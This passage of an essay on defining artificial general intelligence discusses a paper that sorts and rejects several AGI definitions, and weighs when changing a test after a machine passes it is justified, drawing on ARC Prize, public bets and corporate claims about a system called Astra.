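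This is correct, but nobody needs those rules. They are random tables, and no machine of reasonable size could learn most of them either. Hassabis's version is too permissive, because "enough time, memory and data" would make even a pocket calculator with unlimited storage look general. It is more useful to ask how well people learn things that do have a pattern. The same kind of brain has learned to herd goats, prove theorems and fly helicopters, although evolution did not prepare it for helicopters.

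Goldfeder and colleagues go on to sort definitions of AGI in two ways. Some ask what a system can already do and others what it can learn. The range of tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then reject seven well-known definitions for one of three faults:

- **Not feasible:** Legg and Hutter ask for success in too many environments. Here the paper relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem.
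- **Not consistent:** *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet both use human abilities as the model of something general, which the paper says they aren't.
- **Not assessable:** OpenAI's charter would require tests of an ever-growing list of jobs.

If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their goal "well-educated-adult intelligence", the charge of inconsistency would disappear and every score would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the name of a field's goal affects what people build, and that copying humans is too modest an aim. That is a sensible point about research strategy, but it gives no reason to think a machine can't match an educated adult.

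Their proposal suggests they think it can. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. Such a system would satisfy most of the definitions they reject. Their definition also shares a fault with those, since someone has to decide what is important, and parents in Boston and in Kunene would write different lists. So the paper makes AGI impossible only if "general" means unlimited, and is one of the more optimistic papers if "general" means competence comparable to a human's.

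### Moving the goalposts

People who doubt that AGI has arrived are often accused of making the test harder whenever a machine passes it. There is some truth in this. Musser writes that for decades the field redrew the boundary after each advance to keep machines and people apart.

Changing a test can still be justified. A teacher who finds that pupils have memorised last year's answers should write a new exam. It would be different if an unpopular pupil passed honestly and the teacher then also required a published novel. In both cases the test becomes harder after someone passes it, so the timing alone can't show whether the change is justified.

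When critics dismiss a test that a machine has passed, it helps to ask whether they can say what the test failed to measure without mentioning that the machine passed. With chess they can, because Deep Blue had none of the broad intelligence that people expected of a chess champion, and this would have been true even if it had lost. But if someone argues that a test can't have required intelligence *because* a computer passed it, then no computer could ever succeed.

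In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could grease a car, joke and "play office politics", according to Scientific American. So a critic who now asks for social skill or work with tools is asking for abilities that were part of the goal more than 50 years ago. Researchers started with exams and games because those were easier to test. Nobel-level discoveries are harder to defend as a requirement for human-level intelligence, because almost no humans make them.

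ARC Prize handled the problem fairly well. It warned before anyone passed ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't have to change its mind about Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each test to find what AI still lacks. The tests it is considering next may not fit this definition. They would cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. Ordinary people learn new skills all the time, but few do either of those things. If the next test has no human baseline that ordinary people can reach, it won't measure the gap between AI and human learning that ARC Prize's definition describes.

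Walsh's standard can't be saturated. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That was a safe prediction, and his standard is close to Chollet's idea that AGI arrives when such tasks run out. But people can search for failures for as long as they like, and a long enough search would find trivial things that any given adult gets wrong. For a fair test, the searchers would have to say beforehand how long they will look and how many failures count.

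A company that drops a difficult definition of AGI as its deadline approaches is lowering the standard, much as a sceptic raises it by adding a requirement after being proved wrong. The definition in OpenAI's charter sets a high standard, and the company hadn't shown that Astra met it. Brockman relied instead on his own sense that the era had begun, and Huang gave different grounds for each of his two declarations. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age.

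Bets make both kinds of movement easier to see. The mathematician Daniel Litt had bet against AI's ability to write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. He could have raised a new objection to the machine's mathematics, but the terms were already public. Marcus and Brundage's bet runs until the end of 2027 and gives the judges a good deal of discretion, so the two men may still argue about what counts as a paradigm-shifting discovery.
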